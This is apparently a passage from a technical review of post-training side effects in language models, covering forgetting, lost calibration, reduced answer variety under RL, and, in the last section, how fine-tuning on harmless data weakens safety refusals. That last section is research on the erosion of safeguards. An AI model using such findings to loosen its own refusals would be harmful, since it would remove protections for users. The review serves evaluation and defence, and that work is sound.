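| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from an assistant, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
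| Reasoning, from an assistant, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, from an assistant, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of these losses are low to moderate, and far below what older work on catastrophic forgetting would suggest. But Qwen2.5 Coder 7B lost 7.6% of its answers even though its average score hardly changed. Larger models usually forgot somewhat less. Results varied widely among assistants that had further reasoning training on a lot of data, and neither model size nor the amount of data explained the differences. A broad mix of subjects in the training data seemed to help.

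Training on reasoning brought large gains in mathematics, where R1 Distill Llama 8B gained 35.0% of the questions and lost 3.3%. The worst losses were in the groups labelled "culture" and "knowledge", where Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% and 20.6% of the questions after instruction tuning. But these labels are misleading. "Culture" consists of just two tasks, one on understanding sports and one on recommending films, and "knowledge" includes counting objects and a reading comprehension test. Questions on history and law are in the "liberal arts" group, where the same model lost 7.6%, and those on medicine are in the science group, where it lost 5.9%. So the study is weak evidence that factual knowledge is especially fragile.

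Harmon and colleagues report SFT and RL on reasoning together because, unlike in controlled experiments such as *RL's Razor*, the two had similar effects.

They also tried to undo forgetting by merging the earlier and later models, which averages their weights, but this did not help reliably. Mixing even a little of the base model into Qwen2.5 Coder 7B made it worse, and a merged OpenThinker3 7B often repeated words without giving an answer. OpenThinker 7B improved slightly. Earlier work on the alignment tax had found merging useful, and Harmon and colleagues suggest that they may have merged too few checkpoints, only two at a time, or checkpoints that were too far apart. In *CapTrack*, merging reduced forgetting, but mixing in more of the original weights also removed more of the model's new legal skill. Lowering the rank of LoRA adapters involved the same trade-off.

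### Recalling facts without a list of options

All 12 of those benchmarks offer a list of answers, and recognising the right one is usually easier than producing it. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested recall without such a list. They were entering a contest that required a model of at most 32 billion parameters to fill in facts from memory, such as the area of a lake, the countries that border another, or everyone who has won an award. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong entries. The score doesn't measure only recall, because the right response to about a fifth of the items is to give no answer.

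The base model Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 when completing sentences such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is". The instruction-tuned version scored 0.568 through its chat interface, a gap of 0.116. The two systems differed in more than their weights, because the chat system also had its own method for proposing and checking answers. Khalil and Mourad therefore ran the completion system on both models in each of four pairs, so that only the weights differed. The table also includes a smaller test on 100 questions about area, in which they sampled many answers to each question and checked whether any was right.

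| Model pair | Score lost with tuned weights | At least one right sample, base | At least one right sample, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.085 | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.085 | 84% | 47% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.016 | 90% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.000 | 82% | 77% |

So the weights account for about three quarters of the 0.116 gap in Gemma 3 27B, and the chat format and the system around it account for the rest. On the area questions, the tuned model was right 59% of the time in chat and 58% by completion, so completing sentences doesn't seem to put it at a disadvantage. The base model was right 88% of the time. The loss in recall looks real for Gemma 3, but instruction tuning doesn't inevitably cause it, since Gemma 2 27B lost nothing on the full test.

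The loss was largest for exact numbers. The gap between the two Gemma 3 27B models was 0.203 for areas and 0.156 for seating capacities, but only 0.012 for bordering countries, where both models did very well. A broad exam with few questions about exact numbers could easily miss this loss.

Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 forgot facts. The drop in the last two columns supports this but doesn't prove it, because tuned models often give less varied answers, which makes a batch of samples less likely to contain the right one even if the model still holds the fact. Other tests are needed to tell whether such facts are erased or only suppressed.

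*Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned model did as well or better in every pair. One of the pairs was Gemma 3 27B, which lost so much in the contest. However, the study tested something quite different, whether models know how common things are in the US population. A typical task is to estimate how likely people of a given age, sex and income are to have diabetes.

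The models were also poor at this to begin with. On a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformed baseline and 100 is indistinguishable from the survey data, the best open models averaged 17 or 33 on these tasks, depending on how the researchers asked. On a subset of the tasks, giving the overall rate for everyone would have scored 46. A base model with so little of this knowledge can't lose much of it, and tuning raised scores on many tasks from zero, perhaps by making the model better at answering in the required form. Scores on some tasks fell in the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek pairs. The study is a good reason not to assume that base models always know more, but it provides little evidence about whether tuning damages the recall of individual facts.

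### What a model can do and what it does by default

A model can also give a worse answer without having lost any knowledge. It may refuse, leave out facts it could have given, or reply in the wrong format. *CapTrack* therefore sorts its tests into three groups. "CAN" covers what the model can do when prompted well, including knowledge, reasoning and handling other languages. "WILL" covers what it does by default, such as how readily and at what length it answers. "HOW" covers whether it follows instructions correctly, for example by using the requested format or keeping track of a long conversation.

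The team assembled these tests from 28 existing benchmarks, with about 19,300 samples. They tuned seven assistants of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and averaged three runs of the tests. Losses are relative to the original assistant's score, so a drop from 50 to 45 counts as a loss of 10%. Instruction tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average and caused much more forgetting than DPO.

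These are some of the changes after instruction tuning on legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | CAN | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Attempting underspecified tasks | WILL | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Covering the relevant information | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% |
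| Keeping track of a conversation | HOW | −16.6% | −10.2% |

Most of these losses would not have shown up on a test of knowledge alone. Qwen models were generally more stable, but they had losses too. After post-training on legal data, Qwen 3 Next 80B did slightly better on MMLU-Pro (+0.4%) and on a test of following instructions (+0.7%), but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. General instruction data caused about as much forgetting as legal data, though in somewhat different areas.

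Not every drop is harmful. A law firm may prefer shorter answers, and some defaults may have changed to match the style of the training examples. Applying DPO after instruction tuning restored some behaviour. Llama's coverage of relevant information, for instance, rose from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. This suggests the models had not lost the information.

The split between CAN and WILL isn't perfect in practice. The CAN scores come from particular benchmark prompts, so a model that has become more reluctant to answer may also appear to know less. *CapTrack* also reports an average for each ability, which can hide losses. Also counting the individual answers that went from right to wrong would make its tests more informative.

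### Other reasons for a right answer to turn wrong

Counting individual answers makes a comparison more sensitive to real losses, but also to incidental details of the test, of which the prompt often has the largest effect. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports scores for base models with and without worked examples in the prompt. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, adding examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 52.1% to 72.4% but lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama's from 62.1% to 46.4%. Each model's weights stayed the same, so changing the prompt alone can create or hide a difference much larger than most of the losses described above.

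No prompt is perfectly neutral between a base model and an assistant. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples to show them the format, and gave assistants only instructions. When they used the instruction-only prompt for the base and code-trained models too, the code-trained models appeared to forget far more, largely because they wrapped their answers in code. Worked examples removed much of that apparent loss. But examples can also show a model the behaviour that a test is meant to measure, so the researchers left truthfulness and safety tests out of comparisons with base models.

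On MMLU, which supplies many of their questions, the base models also had to answer without written reasoning, while the tuned models could reason first. That probably inflates the gains, especially in mathematics. It may also hide some forgetting, because a model can sometimes work out an answer that it no longer remembers. Where possible, it is better to run both models with and without reasoning, and with several prompts. Choosing the best prompt for each model is fair if the questions used to choose it are separate from the ones scored. Khalil and Mourad used the same 100 questions for both, and they acknowledge that this made their results a little too high.

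Answer extraction can cause equally large errors. Most benchmarks use a short program to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code answered with a number when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside a Python program. By their measure, Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B lost 17.7% of its answers, but some of the replies counted as lost may have been right. Failure to follow the requested format still matters to users who need that format, but it isn't a loss of knowledge. Reviewers can distinguish format failures from lost knowledge by counting replies with no readable answer separately and reading a sample of the answers that changed from right to wrong.

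Token limits matter most for reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer. If the limit cuts them off, the scoring program finds no answer and marks the question wrong. Harmon and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens, which they found sufficient, but only about 4,000 for Qwen2.5 Math 7B and its tuned version, which can't handle more. The tuned version had one of the worst results in the study, with 21.4% forgotten. After reading its replies, the researchers attributed this mainly to its failure to follow the prompt, and some of its output was random text in several languages. Anyone repeating such a test should record how many replies hit the limit.

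Finally, most models choose their words partly at random. Harmon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, a moderate amount of randomness. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ both before and after training, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $p(1-p)$. For a question it gets right 90% of the time, that is 9%, even though nothing has changed. The correction for guessing doesn't cover this, because it assumes that a model always answers correctly when it knows the answer. Taking the most probable answer each time avoids the randomness, but when two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the probabilities can change which one is chosen. Asking both models each question several times is more reliable. A drop from nine right answers out of ten to two is very probably a real loss, but a drop from nine to eight is almost no evidence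 of one.

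## Measuring lost calibration and variety of answers

After post-training, a model can answer as many questions correctly as before and still be less useful. Its confidence may no longer indicate which answers to doubt, or it may repeat the same answer so often that asking again doesn't help. A benchmark that scores one answer per question doesn't detect either loss.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 was an exception. Its calibration curves showed that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before.

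### Expected calibration error

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them should be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

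Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

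A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is informative. The model in this example got 130 of 200 answers right. If it had been 65% confident in every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but users could no longer tell the more reliable answers from the less reliable ones. It is therefore worth reporting two other scores as well:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
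|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 65% and 65% | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It measures only the ranking, so it can't detect overconfidence that is the same on every answer.

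A model's confidence can be measured as the probability it assigns to its answer or as the number it outputs when prompted for its confidence. These measures often differ, so a comparison of two models has to use the same one for both.

### How much calibration tuned models lose

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured the ECE of base models and their official instruction-tuned versions. The results for two of the pairs follow. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

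| Model | Test | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | BBH | 54.3% | 63.3% | 0.022 | 0.325 |
| Gemma 3 12B | GPQA | 34.7% | 33.6% | 0.046 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.024 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH | 46.5% | 50.7% | 0.025 | 0.198 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA | 31.5% | 29.1% | 0.058 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7% | 37.7% | 0.059 | 0.191 |

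Accuracy rose on some tests and fell on others, but calibration got much worse on all of them. On GPQA, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

The tuned models might only seem overconfident because of the chat template, the special markers around each message. To check this, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its template. The table shows the ECE:

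| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Changing only the weights raised the average ECE by 0.131, and adding the template raised it by another 0.027. So tuning itself accounts for about five sixths of the increase. (The paper gives these figures as 13.1% and 2.74%, but they are differences in points. In relative terms, tuning roughly tripled the error.)

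A model that is certain of everything has an ECE equal to its error rate. With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, so it must have been close to certain almost every time. A hard test also leaves room for a larger ECE than an easy one, so an ECE from one test can't serve as the baseline for another. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.167 on MMLU with its template and 0.320 on GPQA. Another team, discussed below, found this model's calibration decent and chose a different tuned version of Llama for that reason.

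Users mostly see what a model writes, not its token probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options in turn. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with their templates. The base models did better, but their stated percentages were still poorly calibrated, unlike their token probabilities.

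A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. When the researchers put an answer in the assistant's turn, the tuned models gave percentages 18 points higher on average than when the same answer was in the user's turn. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points respectively. The wording of the question also differed slightly, and the researchers chose the answers in both cases, so this isn't quite a test of how models judge their own work. But showing a model its answer as if the user had written it is an easy way to get a more realistic figure. A comparison of the base and tuned models should put the answer in the same place for both.

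### Why rewarding right answers raises confidence

Consider questions with two options where A is right 70% of the time and the model has no way of telling when. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives to A. The average pretraining loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so pretraining pushes the model towards an accurate confidence. If training instead rewards only right answers, the expected reward is

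$$0.7\,p + 0.3\,(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A model that samples A 70% of the time is right on 58% of the questions, and a model that always answers A is right on 70%. Higher confidence really does improve the score, but the probability no longer says anything about the 30% of cases where A is wrong.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims to prove that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on a single response. That is too strong, because a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward, though the reward does nothing to preserve that spread.

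Preference training has a similar effect. If most people prefer one answer to another, the tuned model tends to favour it more strongly than people do, and this can carry over to multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that the reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of RL on Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off. They trained it on mathematics with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests:

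| Source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before RL | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| Token probabilities | After RL | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated figure | Before RL | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated figure | After RL | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(The 0.263 and 0.776 are averages of the five separate results. The paper's own summary has 0.248 and 0.796, which don't match them.)

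The positive calibration error (PCE) is meant to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Under the paper's formula, the PCE can't be larger than the ECE, but it is in the second row, so the team presumably averaged over only the overconfident answers. If so, those answers became more overconfident, but only when confidence was measured by token probability. The ECE fell for both kinds of confidence, largely because accuracy rose by 11 points.

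The paper's claim that RL severely damages calibration depends on the measure. The drop in AUROC is a clearer sign of a loss. After RL, the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The reference model was an assistant that was already poorly calibrated, so it had less calibration to lose than a base model would have had.

### Repairing calibration

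The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two options at 95% and 5%, a $T$ of 2 lowers the 95% to 81%. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy can't change. Choosing $T$ requires a set of questions with known answers.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compared it with further training. In the basic version of their method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the model trains on the correct letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. An explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, so they left it out. They tested four models that had been through RLHF or DPO, on held-out questions from the same datasets and on the science exam ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. These are the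 ECEs:

| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature scaling | CFT | ARC-Challenge: before | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

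CFT did better than temperature scaling on familiar datasets, where it also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On the new exam, temperature scaling did as well or better for two of the four models, and it takes almost no compute.

A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions and does include the calibration penalty. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but the ECE was 0.090 instead of 0.024. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only 2 points, so most of the gain on the familiar ones was probably specific to them.

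RL training can include a calibration score in the reward. When Ma and colleagues tested one such method, RLCR, the average ECE fell to 0.14, but accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.4% for plain GRPO. In their own method, DCPO, the model writes its solution first and then a confidence figure. The reward for a right answer affects only the solution tokens, and the reward for accurate confidence affects only the confidence figure. The target for that figure combines whether this attempt was right with the share of attempts at the same problem that were right. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.13. When the team stopped separating the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE doubled.

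Hu and colleagues repaired calibration without any training by merging the base and tuned models. This reduced overconfidence, though merging has had mixed success at restoring lost knowledge. The simplest merge sets the weights to $(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{base} + \lambda\,\theta_{tuned}$, so $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the tuned one. The results below use a variant that interpolates along an arc. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. ToxiGen tests how it handles hateful text, and higher scores are safer.

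| Gemma 3 12B, $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The model merged halfway between the base and tuned models had half the tuned model's ECE and was more accurate than either. Hu and colleagues emphasise this result, but the halfway model also lost 30 points on IFEval and all of the safety gain on ToxiGen. Even at $\lambda = 0.9$, where instruction-following was almost intact, the ToxiGen score was down by 28 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda = 0.9$ cut the ECE on MMLU-Pro from 0.191 to 0.064 with no loss of accuracy, but IFEval fell from 73.0% to 39.2%. Such large changes between $\lambda = 0.9$ and the tuned model are odd, and some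 detail of the test may have differed between the merged models and the official ones.

Most of the merged Qwen2.5 7B models scored one or two points below their base model on ToxiGen, which doesn't quite fit the paper's argument that merging adds no risk because the public base model is at least as unsafe as any merge. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a developer who would be replacing a safety-trained assistant. A merged model needs new safety tests. For anyone who only needs better token probabilities, temperature scaling is the better first step.

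### Variety and repeated attempts

When a model concentrates its probability on one answer, its samples also become more alike. This matters for writing and brainstorming, which have many good answers. Hu and colleagues merged the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B and tested the results on NoveltyBench, which counts how many distinct ideas a model produces for an open-ended prompt. The tuned model's answers were the least varied, and some merges combined variety and quality better than either original model.

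A tuned model may predict the range of people's opinions better than its base model does, even though its own answers are less varied. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the way a group of people will divide over a question. The base model scored 7.7, the tuned model 18.2 and the best merge 20.4.

Variety also matters for problems with a checkable answer. If a program can test each attempt, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries is still useful. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose RL changes a model's success rates on two problems as follows:

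| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per try, problem 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Success per try, problem 2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mean pass@1 | 0.255 | 0.475 |
| Mean pass@256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The average score on a single attempt almost doubles, but the model can no longer solve problem 2. The RL model is still slightly ahead with four attempts per problem, but the original model is better with five or more.

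In practice one draws $n$ samples per problem, counts the $c$ right ones and estimates pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate for a problem is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ include at least one correct answer. With 3 correct answers among 256 samples, the estimate for pass@64 is 0.58. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve is noisy unless the test has many problems.

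### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that losses like the one in the example are common. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with versions trained by RL on checkable tasks. The RL models did better with one attempt ($k = 1$), but the original models overtook them on every mathematics test as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

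The team also followed Qwen2.5 7B through GRPO training, with separate training and test problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

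Over the whole run, pass@256 on the test problems fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 problems. Most of that loss came after step 150, when pass@256 fell by 4.4 points while pass@1 rose by 3.2, so anyone who relies on repeated attempts would have done better to stop training early.

The loss doesn't seem inevitable. In the same study, a model trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, scored 28.0% at pass@1 on the test problems, nearly three times the original model's score. Its pass@256 was 69.7%, slightly above the original's 69.1%. PPO and RLOO didn't lower pass@256 either, but adding a small KL penalty to GRPO made pass@128 much worse.

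Sampling at a higher temperature can make an RL model's answers more varied again. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the RL model's output was about as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so sampling settings don't fully explain the loss.

They concluded that RL only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, the original 7B model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a range of programming problems, the RL model failed to solve four that the original could solve and solved one that the original couldn't. The broader claim that every line of reasoning in the RL model already exists in the original has less support. It rests partly on a comparison of the probabilities the original model assigns to the RL model's solutions,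 which covered just two problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that many of the original models' successes are lucky. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. They called this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the written reasoning before the answer.

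Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. By this measure, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed clearly ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less apparent on the easier tests MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva. The team suggests that the base model could already solve the easier problems within a few tries, and that Minerva contains too much physics for a model trained only on mathematics.

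Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, GRPO will on average make sound reasoning more likely, even though it rewards only the answers. A model could still lose rare solutions to particular problems, and some flawed reasoning may remain. Late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those right answers came from flawed reasoning.

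Lucky guesses are therefore a serious problem for pass@k on AIME, but they can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. The original models also overtook the RL models on programming, where guessing a program that passes a full set of tests is close to impossible. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the original model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it solved. On AIME it did so for 5 of 6, with a seventh unclear. These samples are small, but one sound solution is enough to show that the model could solve a problem without guessing.

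In some cases, RL did extend that reach. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported gains in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was especially persistent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems where guessing is again unlikely to help. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, can also extend it. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a distilled 7B model scored well above its base model at every $k$.

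### Which solutions disappear

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses are concentrated in "boundary" problems, which the base model rarely solves but can still solve with many attempts. Zhou sorts problems by the base model's success rate $p$ on a single try:

- **Solved easily:** $p$ is above 0.6.
- **Reachable:** $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.6.
- **Boundary:** $p$ is below 0.1, but pass@256 is above 0.4. This means that $p$ is at least about 0.002.
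- **Out of reach:** pass@256 is 0.4 or lower.

Problem 2 in the example, with a success rate of 0.01, is a boundary problem. If GRPO samples eight attempts at it, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. But updates from other problems still change the shared weights and make the model's output less varied. The model may therefore become very unlikely to solve Problem 2 before it has sampled a right answer.

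The mathematical part of Zhou's account assumes its most important step, that training commits the model to wrong answers when right ones are rare enough. But the account can still be tested. It predicts that pass@256 will change little on easy and out-of-reach problems, and that most of the losses will be on boundary problems. Zhou reports this pattern for Qwen2.5 7B across 3,000 problems.

Zhou also tested a remedy. Before training on a problem, Zhou samples eight answers from the base model. If at least one is right, GRPO proceeds as usual. If none is, a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model replaces the reward for that problem. Over three training runs on Omni-MATH, this improved both pass@1 and coverage with many attempts compared with ordinary GRPO. But the check is crude, because a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time would get all eight answers wrong about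 two thirds of the time. The penalty would then hold the model back on a problem it might have learned to solve.

Zhou used separate samples to sort the problems and to measure the base model's pass@k, and anyone looking for lost solutions should do the same. Suppose a developer selects problems that the base model solved once in 256 attempts, and its true success rate on each is 1 in 256. Given another 256 attempts at each problem, the unchanged base model would fail 37% of them. If the developer retested only the RL model, failures like these would all look like losses caused by training.

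## Measuring weakened safety behaviour after further tuning

Post-training teaches an assistant to refuse harmful requests, and later training can weaken that behaviour. Measuring the change therefore means comparing the further-tuned model with the safety-trained assistant, not the base model.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

The first clear demonstration came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tuned two assistants for a single pass through public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. GPT-4 judged the replies, and these are the shares it rated harmful:

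| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures for the same model differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after tuning, so it can't explain the rise. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Training for more passes didn't always make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues suspect that overtrained models had become worse at answering harmful requests, a loss of ability that can make a model look safer than it did before.

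Later work found similar losses in newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on grade-school mathematics made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced safety more. Reinforcement learning (RL) may weaken safety less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL on automatically checked mathematics and code tasks preserved safety on five benchmarks. This would be expected if RL keeps a model closer to its starting point.

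Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the content of the answers matters or just the process of training. They had Llama 3.2 1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then trained it on those. It ended up far less harmful than after training on the original answers, and with the Dolly questions it was even slightly safer after one pass. So the main cause was probably how much the new answers differed from the model's own. (*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a geometric explanation, in which tuning disrupts the mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal.)

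### How much a test result can vary

Fraser and colleagues mainly studied how repeatable safety measurements are. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Alpaca and Dolly, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which fix chance details such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. This produced 150 checkpoints, including those from models trained on self-written answers. They tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories, and used a judge model to classify whether each reply gave substantial help.

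Training on the original answers made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but how much depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes with identical settings helped with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Repeated tests of the same checkpoint also gave different scores, which generally varied more for tuned models than for the originals. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

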